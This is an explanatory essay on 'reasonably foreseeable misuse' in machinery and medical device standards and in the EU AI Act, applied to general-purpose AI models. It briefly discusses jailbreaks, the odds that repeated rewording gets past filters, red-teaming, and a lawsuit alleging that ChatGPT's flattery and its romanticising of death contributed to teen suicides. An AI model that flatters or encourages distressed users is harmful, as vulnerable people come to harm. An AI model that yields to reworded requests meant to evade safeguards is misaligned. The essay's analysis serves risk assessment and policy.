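# Reasonably foreseeable misuse: from machinery safety to general-purpose AI models

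## How machinery safety defines foreseeable misuse

In product safety, reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use of a product that its maker did not intend but could have predicted. Makers must take such uses into account during design. Engineers have developed the concept most fully for machinery. ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard on machine safety, contains a procedure for finding and reducing the risks of any machine. European machinery law also uses the concept of foreseeable misuse, and in 2024 the European Union carried it over into the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

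### Hazard, hazardous situation, hazardous event and harm

A workpiece jams in a metal press, which shapes sheet metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a fixed table. According to the manual, the operator should stop the press, cut the power and free the piece with a hook. That takes five minutes and work is piling up, so the operator opens the side door, leaves the motor running and pulls the piece out by hand. When the piece comes free, the slide drops and crushes two of the operator's fingers.

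ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the standard's new edition, defines a separate term for each part of this accident. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, here the crushed fingers. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving slide, which remains a hazard even when nobody is near it. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, and here it begins when the operator's hand passes the door. A hazardous event is an event that can turn such a situation into harm, here the drop of the slide. The operator may have reached in fifty times before without such an event, which would be one reason for doing it again.

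Each term marks a different place to intervene. A door that stops the motor as it opens prevents the hazardous situation. A steel block that holds the slide up prevents the hazardous event. Removing the hazard requires changing the slide itself, for example by making the gap too small for a finger. ISO also distinguishes hazards that are always present during use, like the motion of the slide, from those that appear unexpectedly, like a sudden restart when the power returns.

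Real accidents can look much like the invented one. Occupational Health & Safety's *Company Fined After Poorly Guarded Planer Partially Severs Worker's Fingers* (2026) covers a British case in which investigators found that the access doors of a wood planer had no interlocking guards and the moving cutter blades were within a worker's reach. An interlocking guard is linked to the control system so that the dangerous movement cannot start until the guard is closed, and stops if someone opens it.

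The press operator plainly misused the press. Whether the designer should have planned for it depends on what counts as foreseeable.

### The definition in five texts

ISO 12100 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as the use of a machine in a way the designer did not intend, but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It defines intended use as use in accordance with the information the manufacturer supplies.

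Four other texts define the same term. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives standards writers in all fields a common vocabulary for safety. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, sets the legal requirements for machinery on the European market. Its successor is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The fourth text is the AI Act, whose definitions the European Commission has put online as *Article 3*.

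| Text | What people use | Yardstick for misuse | Source of the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 (2025 draft) | a machine | what the designer intended | readily predictable human behaviour |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | a product or system | what the supplier intended | readily predictable human behaviour |
| European Union, Machinery Directive | machinery | the instructions for use | readily predictable human behaviour |
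| European Union, Machinery Regulation | machinery or a related product | the instructions for use | readily predictable human behaviour |
| European Commission, AI Act Article 3(13) | an AI system | the intended purpose | reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems |

ISO defines intended use by the written information but misuse by the designer's intention. A use that the designer intended but never wrote down is therefore neither intended use nor misuse. The two machinery laws avoid this gap by defining both terms by the instructions. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's promotional and sales materials and statements. A provider that advertises a chatbot as a source of medical advice would thus have trouble describing medical advice as misuse.

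In 2021 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved a short guide, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*. It offers "common understandings" instead of definitions, on the grounds that industries define the terms too differently. The guide adds a category of "other expected use" for uses that the manual does not mention but that nobody would call misuse. It also limits foreseeable misuse to lawful behaviour, and the ISO draft likewise excludes illegal misuse from the assessment.

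The four older definitions define what is foreseeable by whether the behaviour is readily predictable, which a designer can check (see the last column of the table). The AI Act's definition is circular because it defines foreseeable misuse as the result of foreseeable behaviour, which leaves open how hard a provider must look. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), a legal analysis of the 2021 proposal, suggests a rule of thumb for the related question of when a risk is foreseeable. The higher the potential impact, the more effort the provider must put into foreseeing it, so a provider could hardly ever excuse a catastrophe as unforeseeable. This rule is a scholar's proposal and is not in the text of the law.

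The AI Act's main addition to the machinery definitions is misuse through "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Suppose one company's shopping assistant passes text from a web page to another company's payment system, which treats the text as an order. The payment system has been used outside its purpose, although no person did anything unusual. None of the machinery definitions would count this as misuse. The Machinery Regulation covers interaction separately, in its rules on risk assessment, and only between machines that are planned to work together as one whole. The AI Act's definition is not limited to planned combinations, so it can cover interactions between systems whose makers have never heard of each other.

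### Systems and models

The AI Act's definition applies to AI systems, and it does not mention models. The difference matters for general-purpose AI models.

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The AI Act's definition, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires such a model to display "significant generality" and perform its tasks competently. The definition applies however the provider brings the model to market, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping before release. A general-purpose AI system is a product based on such a model. A downstream provider is a company that builds a product or service on another company's model, although the Act also uses the term for a company that builds on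 its own model.

Under ISO's definition, a machine's components are joined together "for a specific application". A general-purpose AI model has no specific application until somebody gives it one. The closest parallel in the Machinery Regulation is partly completed machinery, such as a robot arm without a gripper, which needs further construction before it can do its particular job. In the European Union, its manufacturer must still follow the general principles of risk assessment.

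The AI Act defines both "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in terms of the use of an AI system. Read literally, Article 3 therefore means that a company that supplies only a model has no intended purpose against which to measure misuse. The Act does use foreseeability to define systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. This definition covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The provider has to foresee these effects rather than particular ways of using the model. The range of effects is also much wider than in ISO 12100, which defines harm as injury or damage to health and leaves property and the environment out of scope.

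### From liability law to the AI Act

The idea is older than the term. American courts of the 1960s started from intended use. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood had flown out of a combination power tool and struck a man who was using the tool as a lathe. The Supreme Court of California held the manufacturer liable, partly because the man had used the tool as intended. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), General Motors argued that it did not intend its cars for collisions. A federal appeals court replied that collisions are a foreseeable part of driving, and that a carmaker must take reasonable care to design for them. Similarly, under the European product liability directive of 1985, whether a product is defective depends partly on how people could reasonably be expected to use it.

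Machinery law requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse before they sell a machine, whereas liability law applies after someone has been hurt. The first Machinery Directive, of 1989, required manufacturers to consider normal use and other uses they could reasonably expect. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" was in the European standard EN 292-1 by 1991. ISO reissued that standard as a technical report, *Safety of machinery* (1992).

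The term had no entry of its own there. It stood inside the definition of intended use, which involved following the instruction handbook while "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse". A note listed the behaviour that designers should particularly consider:

- incorrect behaviour that results from normal carelessness, but not from deliberate misuse;
- a person's reflexes when something malfunctions or fails;
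- taking the "line of least resistance" in carrying out a task;
- for some machines, especially those for non-professional use, the foreseeable behaviour of people such as children or disabled people.

The operator at the jammed press fits this list well, because something has gone wrong and reaching in is the quickest way to fix it. The 1991 list is in some ways more useful to a designer than the later definitions, because it names kinds of behaviour to look for.

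By 2006 the Machinery Directive defined foreseeable misuse separately from intended use, and the Machinery Regulation repeats the definition almost word for word. The AI Act adopted the term, and Schuett found that the risk management process in Article 9 of the proposed Act also seemed to follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, although the proposal did not cite it. The three kinds of risk reduction in Article 9 also resembled those in the guide. But Article 9 applied only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applications. Two presidencies of the Council, which represents member state governments, proposed extending it to general-purpose systems, but how to regulate those systems was still in dispute when Schuett wrote.

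### The five steps

ISO prescribes five steps in a fixed order, and both machinery laws contain the same five. For the press, they run as follows.

1. Determine the limits of the machine. The designer states who will use the press, for what, where and for how long. The limits include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so clearing a jam by hand goes on record here.
2. Identify the hazards and the hazardous situations. The designer goes through the life of the press from transport to scrapping, and lists what could hurt someone in each task. The moving slide is on the list, and so are the electrical supply and the noise.
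3. Estimate the risk of each hazard and hazardous situation. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Crushed fingers are a severe injury, and a press that jams every day gives many occasions for it. Often the data allow only a qualitative estimate.
4. Evaluate the risk. The designer decides whether it needs further reduction. ISO's benchmark is tolerable risk, the level that people accept in a given context on the current values of society, with the legal requirements as a minimum.
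5. Eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk. Changes to the design come first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user.

The first three steps make up risk analysis, which becomes risk assessment when evaluation is added. If a protective measure creates a new hazard, such as a powered door that can trap a hand, the designer repeats the procedure. The risk that remains at the end is called residual risk. ISO distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the smaller amount that should remain once the user has also taken measures.

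ISO also tells designers to put safety throughout the machine's life first, followed by the machine's ability to do its job, its usability and its cost. It advises them to put their resources into reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision. This is sensible advice for the press, because a designer doesn't need to know whether a hand will be under the slide once in 8,000 cycles or once in 12,000 before fitting an interlock to the door.

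Designers first account for misuse when they set the machine's limits, at the very start of the process. If a designer leaves out clearing jams by hand at that point, they may never consider the slide as a hazard for that task, and the later steps then won't address it. A competent designer can avoid this omission fairly easily with a press, because people do a limited number of things with one and decades of accidents have shown which of them go wrong.

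### Why the designer carries the duty

The duty to foresee misuse rests on the designer and on the manufacturer who sells the machine. In ISO's usage, "designer" can include an integrator who combines several machines, a supplier, or a user who modifies a machine in a way that affects safety. The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for substantial modifications, which are unplanned changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk and call for significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment to check the machine against the legal requirements.

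One reason for this arrangement is that the manufacturer has detailed knowledge of the machine's design and production, which, according to the preamble to the EU's Machinery Regulation, makes it best placed to assess conformity. Another is that, according to ISO, measures taken at the design stage are preferable to measures taken by the user and usually more effective. When the press operator sees that the feed jams, for example, only the manufacturer can redesign the feed for every press it sells.

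The Machinery Regulation requires more of a manufacturer than printing "Never reach into the press" in the manual and on the door. The manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then take protective measures against the risks it cannot eliminate, and then inform users about the risks that remain. It must also design the machine to prevent abnormal use wherever such use would create a risk. The European Union's 2006 directive already imposed both requirements. To deal with jams, the manufacturer must take all necessary steps to prevent accidental blockage of moving parts. Where a blockage remains likely, it must, when appropriate, supply the protective devices and tools for clearing it safely. The manual then explains how to use them.

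EU machinery law defines misuse as use outside the instructions, so another instruction is least likely to work on the people whose behaviour creates the risk. ISO similarly says that the designer has to provide good information, but that the measures described in that information reduce risk only if the user carries them out. In *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, argues that standards for particular products should therefore cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

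This duty makes a manufacturer answer to some extent for other people's carelessness, but it covers only behaviour that is readily predictable. Where the state of the art does not allow the manufacturer to meet a requirement fully, the Regulation requires it to come as close as possible. Objections to this kind of responsibility came up during the negotiations on the AI Act. Schuett reports that the French and Czech presidencies of the Council proposed to confine Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information.

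### The state of the revision

The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010. The first draft of its replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, failed in a vote that closed on 8 March 2025. A second draft went to ISO's members on 28 October 2025 and also failed, in a vote that closed on 24 December. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by the safety software company IBF Solutions, describes two objections from the French Ministry of Labour. One was that the second draft allowed weaker protection around moving transmission parts than the Machinery Regulation does, and the committee changed that passage. The other was that the draft's flowchart lets a designer stop once a risk is tolerable and so bypass the Regulation's order of measures. The third draft keeps the flowchart unchanged.

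Voting on the third draft began on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026). The voting period is twelve weeks, so it was due to end in October. Germany's public comment period was shorter and ended on 14 September, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. As of early December 2026, the outcome of the vote is still unclear. The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, and IBF Solutions expects the 2010 edition will have to serve as its supporting standard for the time being.

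The result matters little for foreseeable misuse. The definition is identical in the second and third drafts, and IBF Solutions does not list the term among those added, deleted or revised since 2010. The additions concern other matters, including artificial intelligence inside machines. For example, ISO's second draft includes restrictions on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train it, among the limits of a machine.

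## Which misuse counts: shortcuts, crime and attack

### Careless and hurried users

The people in ISO's examples of foreseeable misuse mean no harm. When designers look for hazards, the October 2025 draft of ISO 12100 requires them to consider how an operator might behave unexpectedly or misuse the machine. ISO gives these examples:

- an operator loses control of the machine, especially a hand-held or mobile one;
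- a person reacts by reflex when something malfunctions or goes wrong;
- someone loses concentration, is under psychological stress or is careless;
- someone takes the "path of least resistance" in carrying out a task;
- someone feels pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances;
- children, disabled people or other particular groups behave differently from the typical operator;
- untrained or inexperienced operators accidentally disable a safety function.

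Psychological stress, pressure to keep the machine running and the accidental disabling of safety functions were not on the 1991 list.

The operator at the jammed press deliberately ignored what the manual said. The 1991 list covered normal carelessness "but not" deliberate misuse, yet it also included the line of least resistance, which people usually take on purpose. The two entries are compatible only if "deliberate misuse" means something narrower, such as misuse intended to cause damage.

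It is easy to predict that users of AI products will take shortcuts much like the press operator's. A lawyer may file a chatbot's answer without looking up the cases it cites. A programmer may approve every action that a coding agent proposes because reading them all takes too long. The harder cases involve people who break the law or want to hurt someone.

### Crime and cyberattack in machinery rules

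Clause 4 of the draft excludes from risk assessment any misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable. The next sentence requires designers to consider cyber threats that could affect safety. The draft failed its vote, so neither sentence is in force, and the final edition may be worded differently.

The two sentences treat similar crimes differently. Suppose a worker wants to injure a colleague. The draft does not require the designer to consider that the worker might force the colleague's hand under the slide of the press, but it does require the designer to consider that the worker might break into the control system from home and drop the slide while the colleague is clearing a jam. Both acts are crimes with the same motive and the same injury, and Clause 4 gives no reason for the difference. One possible reason is that the designer built the control system and can secure it, whereas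 a heavy press can always crush a hand that someone forces into it.

Illegality is also a poor test for ordinary shortcuts. Workplace safety law in many countries forbids workers from bypassing a guard, so a literal reading of clause 4 would remove some of the most predictable misuse from the assessment. A company that sells the same product in many countries would also find the same behaviour criminal in some and lawful in others.

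According to ISO's draft, a cybersecurity breach introduces no new hazards but can start a hazardous event. The draft lists breaches among the reasons a machine may malfunction, along with software errors, power supply disturbances and the "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence. This view of breaches works well for a press, because an intruder can make the slide fall at the wrong moment, but the designer has already listed the falling slide as a hazard.

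One could make the same argument about a jailbreak, a method of getting an AI model to act against its designer's intentions. A jailbreak gives the model no new abilities. This is reassuring only if the developer already knows what the model can do, which is much harder to know for a general-purpose model than for a press.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses malicious outsiders. Its preamble calls for proportionate measures against them, limited to protecting the safety of the product, and leaves wider cybersecurity to other laws. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, which contains the design requirements, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that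 lead to a hazardous situation.

European law therefore already applies the foreseeability test to malicious acts, at least when they are attacks on the machine itself. It does not require the manufacturer to consider people using a properly working machine to commit a crime elsewhere. Such misuse is a central concern for general-purpose AI models. A fraudster who writes scam messages with a chatbot is an ordinary customer of the chatbot's provider, and the victim may never have used the product.

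### Intentional misuse of medical devices

Medical device makers work with a broader concept. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse almost exactly as ISO 12100 does. It adds two notes, which say that predictable behaviour includes the behaviour of all types of users, lay and professional, and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

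The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, illustrated the difference in a March 2025 article. In one example, a patient shares a lancet for blood samples with family members, despite instructions to use each lancet only once. The act is intentional and the manufacturer can easily predict it, so it belongs in the risk analysis. In another, a hospital technician switches off a respirator's alarms because they are distracting.

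The respirator case is what IEC 62366-1, a separate standard on usability, calls "abnormal use", meaning a conscious violation of normal use that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the user interface. The standard's examples include sabotage and gross negligence. According to the Johner Institute, IEC 62366-1 applies to a "good user" who makes mistakes and excludes abnormal use, while ISO 14971 also applies to the "bad user" and covers abnormal use whenever it is foreseeable. On this reading, a device maker could have to plan even for sabotage if it is foreseeable.

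The institute also proposes a strict test, under which a manufacturer would have to classify an action as foreseeable once it has occurred. Its example of unforeseeable misuse is a surgeon who tries out a disposable general-purpose scalpel in experimental microsurgery on nerves. Under this test, that use would become foreseeable after the first such operation came to light.

Intentional misuse can be good professional practice. Agarwal (2023), in *ISO 14971 Fundamentals*, discusses surgeons who use surgical mesh in breast operations, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared or approved any mesh for that use. They are technically misusing the device, but they are exercising professional judgment, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Agarwal adds that many manufacturers rely on the usability standard alone, which leaves a gap wherever abnormal use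 is frequent.

ISO 14971 thus covers misuse whatever its motive, provided the behaviour is readily predictable. For products with very many users, this could include crime.

### Whether crime is predictable at scale

If a product has *N* users and a share *p* of them is malicious, the expected number of malicious users is *N* × *p*. If *p* is one in a million, a manufacturer that sells 10,000 machines, each with one operator, can expect 0.01 malicious operators, and the chance of having at least one is about 1%. That chance passes 50% at about 700,000 users. A provider with a billion accounts, one per person, can expect 1,000 malicious users and is practically certain to have at least one.

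The result does not depend much on the exact rate. If only one user in 100 million were malicious, a billion accounts would still include ten. The rate would have to fall to one in 100 billion to match the machine maker's 0.01, and 100 billion is more than ten times the number of people alive.

Whether this makes crime "readily predictable human behaviour" depends on whose behaviour the phrase refers to. Crime is never readily predictable for a given user, since almost nobody who opens an account is planning one, but it is close to certain across the whole population of users at this scale. Existing practice gives some support to applying the phrase to the whole population. Designers of industrial machines have to consider children, even though children are rarely near one, and a single occurrence is enough to meet the Johner Institute's test.

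The arithmetic shows that someone will try, but not who they are, how they will do it or whether they will succeed. The 1,000 malicious users might all be petty fraudsters, or one might want to build a weapon, and these cases need quite different safeguards. If each user had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes would be 0.1, but the calculation includes no estimate of that chance.

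The rate of criminal misuse depends partly on what the product can do. Few people buy a metal press to commit a crime, but a model that is good at writing scam messages will attract scammers, who may open several accounts each.

Another objection is that this argument makes every misuse foreseeable. Among a billion people, somebody will do almost anything, so if one occurrence is enough, the word "foreseeable" no longer limits the designer's duty. The Johner Institute warns against equating the conceivable with the foreseeable, but also against dismissing something as unforeseeable when the manufacturer merely failed to anticipate it. A reasonable solution is to include criminal misuse in the assessment and decide how much work it deserves based on its likelihood and severity. Estimating these requires knowing much more about the criminals than how many to expect.

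### Threat profiles in NIST AI 800-1

In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the first draft of its guidelines for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Dual-use foundation models are broadly trained models that are, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The draft defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm, and it leaves accidents out of scope.

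"Misuse" in this document therefore covers nearly the opposite of the behaviour on ISO's list.

| Behaviour | ISO 12100 (2025 draft) | ISO 14971 | U.S. AI Safety Institute, AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex or lapse of concentration | included | included | excluded |
| Deliberate shortcut without a wish to harm | included if predictable and legal | included if predictable | excluded |
| Deliberate harm by someone using the product | excluded if illegal | included if predictable | included if it threatens public safety |
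| Break-in to the product itself | included if it affects safety | included | included |

The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), keeps this scope. It recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model's capabilities would be relevant to, and the harm that could result. One capability can lead to several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a nation state might both use a model to find security flaws in software but use the results differently.

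At that stage the model does not yet exist, so the developer predicts its capabilities from similar models already on the market. The developer also collects information on how often people misuse those models and how well their safeguards work. A machine designer uses the accident history of earlier machines in a similar way.

The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat. The first draft recommended estimating the scale, frequency or probability of attempts. The second recommends considering the motivations, willingness and capacity of malicious actors, and how many there may be. The base-rate calculation provides only their number.

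The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives several reasons why attempts at misuse may not lead to harm. Serious attacks often require a long chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. An attacker may also need physical infrastructure or restricted materials. Some attackers may already have tools that suit them better. Its guidelines therefore deal only with marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what malicious people could do without it. Under this approach, even 1,000 would-be attackers using a model would add little risk if they could get the same help from a search engine.

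The second draft also distinguishes unauthorised access, such as a thief breaking in and copying a model, from unauthorised use, such as a customer with a legitimate account jailbreaking the model or violating the terms of service. Under the guidelines, developers should deal with both. The ISO draft requires designers to consider break-ins but excludes a customer's misuse when it is illegal.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* are voluntary. NIST invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025.

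### Attackers adapt to safeguards

A machine designer could accept that crime is foreseeable and still object to handling it with the machinery procedure. Careless operators are trying to finish a job and mostly do not look for weaknesses in a guard. Some will bypass a guard that slows them down, but they have no reason to if the safe way is also the quickest. An attacker, however, wants the harmful result itself, or something that comes with it, and will keep looking for a way to get it.

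This changes what it means for a safeguard to be effective. A machine guard that stops 99 out of 100 careless hands prevents about 99% of the injuries. But if a chatbot filter blocks 99 out of 100 wordings of a harmful request, an attacker who tries 100 independent wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal and can share what works. The U.S. AI Safety Institute said in January 2025 that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone reframes the request or adds text to it. Particular safeguards have changed since then, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success.

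A developer can't count every blocked request as a prevented attack, but the filter is still useful because many malicious users are not persistent. Someone who asks for help with a fraud on a whim may give up after one refusal.

Past data are also less useful for predicting attacks than accidents. If a type of press injured 20 operators last year and nothing about the work has changed, a similar number is a fair guess for next year. But the number of successful attacks on an AI model can stay at zero for months and then jump when somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Even for machines, ISO warns designers not to presume that the risk is low because there is no history of accidents.

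For these reasons, developers need methods from computer security as well as from machine safety. One such method is red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat a model's safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and comparing its expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. If the red team has less, the developer should make its task easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model. A machine designer studying how a tired operator clears a jam doesn't need to make this comparison.

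Security methods do not replace the study of ordinary behaviour, though. A developer that followed only NIST AI 800-1 could examine terrorists and hackers in detail and never consider a lonely teenager, who is not a malicious actor. The best-known court case about AI and misuse concerns such a user.

### Foreseeability in court

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after discussing suicide for months with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in the California Superior Court in San Francisco. According to Carrier Management (2025), the lawsuit includes claims of wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

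OpenAI responded that the harm resulted from Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. The company relied on its user agreement. Its lawyers said the model had directed Raine to support resources more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder. The family disputes this account and accuses OpenAI of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about flattery and safety. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

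By the standards of machine safety, most of OpenAI's list would be irrelevant. Foreseeable misuse is by definition a use the designer did not intend, and a user agreement resembles the warning in the press's manual. Only the claim that the use was unforeseeable would take it outside the definition. ISO's list includes psychological stress and the behaviour of children, so a designer who followed it would have to consider a distressed teenager.

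OpenAI's own account also makes the claim of unforeseeability harder to defend. If the model pointed Raine to help more than 100 times, its developer had presumably expected some users to talk about suicide. The company could reply that it foresaw such conversations but not the way Raine got around the warnings. That reply has some force, since a company can foresee a kind of misuse without foreseeing every form it takes. But disguising a request closely resembles the reframing that the U.S. AI Safety Institute described as a common weakness. These comparisons do not settle the legal question, because a California court applies its own law, not ISO 12100.

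As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether any court has ruled on the misuse defence in the Raine case. The wider litigation has grown to 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in the same court, before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old boy who, according to his father, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The complaint alleges that the conversations later turned to dark philosophical ideas, and that the chatbot romanticised death when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts.

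A central question in these lawsuits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. Even if OpenAI wins this point, foreseeability will still matter for the negligence claims, because reasonable care depends partly on the harm a company could have foreseen.

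The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, largely settles the question of software by counting it as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine user's lack of concentration or the foreseeable behaviour of children, both of which resemble examples on ISO's list.

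Under the Directive, if a security flaw makes a product defective, a third party's exploiting the flaw does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. But the injured person's own fault can reduce or remove that liability, so a company in OpenAI's position could still raise the user's conduct as a defence.

The Directive is less clear about someone who uses a working product to commit a crime against others. A court would probably hesitate to call fraud "not unreasonable" misuse. The victim could still argue that a chatbot without safeguards against fraud is defective, since the test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect.

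## Setting limits for a system with open-ended uses

In the first step of the risk assessment, the designer sets the limits of the press and records the unsafe way of clearing a jam as part of them. The October 2025 draft of ISO 12100 divides these limits into use, space, time and other limits. Setting them is routine for a press, but it assumes the designer knows what the product is for.

### The limits of a press

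Use limits include the intended use, the foreseeable misuse and the people concerned. For the press, the designer begins with the operating modes, such as continuous stamping and single strokes for setting up, and with the ways people intervene after a malfunction. ISO then requires designers to consider, where relevant, users' sex, age and dominant hand, and any limits on their sight, hearing, size or strength. Designers must also consider how much training operators, maintenance staff, apprentices and the general public are likely to have. A manufacturer that lacks specific information about its users should use general data, such as body measurements for the population.

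Setting limits also means considering people who never use the press. ISO groups them by what they are likely to know. Operators of neighbouring machines probably understand the hazard, while office staff may know the site's safety rules but not the hazards of the press. Visitors, including children, may know neither. A warning light would therefore protect the machine operators much more than the children.

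Space limits cover how far the slide travels, how much room people need to run and maintain the press, and where the controls and the power supply are. Time limits cover the service intervals and the expected life of the press and its wearing parts. The estimate of that life has to allow for misuse. Other limits include the material that goes into the press and whether the press can stand outdoors.

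*ISO/TR 14121-2*, a practical guide to risk assessment from ISO, suggests describing a machine both by its parts and functions, such as control, feeding and lifting, and by the tasks people carry out with it. It recommends involving operation and maintenance staff in the task analysis, because the easiest or quickest way to do a job may differ from the one in the manual. A designer working only from drawings could describe every part of the press correctly and still not foresee that someone might reach in through the side door.

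All the later steps use this information. Under the guide's method, the designer lists hazards by examining each task within the limits. To estimate risk, the designer needs to know how many people enter the danger zone, how often and for how long. To evaluate it, the designer may compare the press with a similar machine, but only if the two have comparable uses, misuses and conditions. In ISO's example, a designer who compares a band saw for meat with one for wood must assess the risks that come from the different material. The choice of a guard also depends on the limits, since an opening too narrow for an adult's hand may let a child's hand through.

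### Products without a specific application

The "specific application" in ISO's definition of a machine also appears in EU law. The preamble to the Machinery Regulation explains it as the "well-defined operations for which the product is designed". The Regulation also counts a machine as complete if it lacks only the software for the application the manufacturer foresees, so a machine can have a purpose in law before it is able to work.

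A general-purpose AI model has no such purpose. The table compares the press with a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) and with a model that its developer offers to other companies.

| Limit | Metal press | Coding agent inside one company | General-purpose model offered to other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | shaping sheet metal | changing the company's own code | any task that the terms of use do not forbid |
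| People | operators, maintenance staff, visitors | the company's programmers and the customers who run the code | anyone a downstream provider admits, and anyone they affect |
| Space | the travel of the slide and the floor around it | the files, accounts and networks the agent can reach | whatever each product connects to the model |
| Time | service life and service intervals | number of steps before a person checks the work | until the last product stops using the model |

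A designer could base a risk assessment on either of the first two columns. The last column mostly refers to decisions that other companies have not yet made.

ISO faced this problem in ISO/TR 22100-5, its January 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery. The report covers applications "designed to act within specific limits" and excludes those designed to act beyond specified limits, with possibly unpredictable effects. It plainly covers a camera system that sorts stamped parts into good and faulty ones. A general-purpose model is harder to classify, because its developer did not design it to exceed its limits but never specified any. The reason for the exclusion still seems to apply, since the model's effects are hard to predict. A manufacturer that wanted its press to obey any spoken instruction would get little help from the report unless it first limited the press to a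 fixed set of instructions.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes more allowance for open-ended uses. Its preamble discusses machines that learn new actions and work in unstructured places such as construction sites. Under the regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment should include risks from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. But that again requires the manufacturer to know how the behaviour should evolve.

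A measured failure rate is hard to interpret without limits on how the system will be used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note that traditional safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while jailbreaks of AI models succeeded in tens of percent of test attempts. Whether that jailbreak rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, which AI developers' safety frameworks largely leave out. A jailbreak could kill someone if the model controls a syringe pump, but would be only a nuisance if the model recommends films.

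A developer therefore needs something to put in place of the single intended use. There are at least four candidates.

### The usage policy as a statement of intended use

For most models, the closest equivalent to an instruction handbook is the provider's usage policy, a set of terms that customers accept. These policies typically forbid uses such as fraud, weapons development and sexual material involving children. If misuse means use outside the instructions, as in EU machinery law, any breach of the policy is misuse. This definition has practical advantages, because the policy already exists and applies to every customer, and the provider can close the accounts of people who break it.

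The manual for the press describes one intended use and excludes all others, whereas a usage policy lists prohibited uses and allows the rest. A lawyer who files a chatbot's answer without checking the cases may not have broken any of its terms. If every use the policy allows counts as intended, most of the careless, tired and hurried people on ISO's list of foreseeable misuse would be intended users, and an assessor looking for misuse would miss them.

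The result is even stranger when combined with the ISO draft, which excludes illegal misuse from the assessment. If a provider permits every lawful use and forbids every unlawful one, all misuse is illegal, so the assessment covers none of it. Real policies also forbid some lawful uses, so the assessment would include a short list of misuses but still omit most of what goes wrong.

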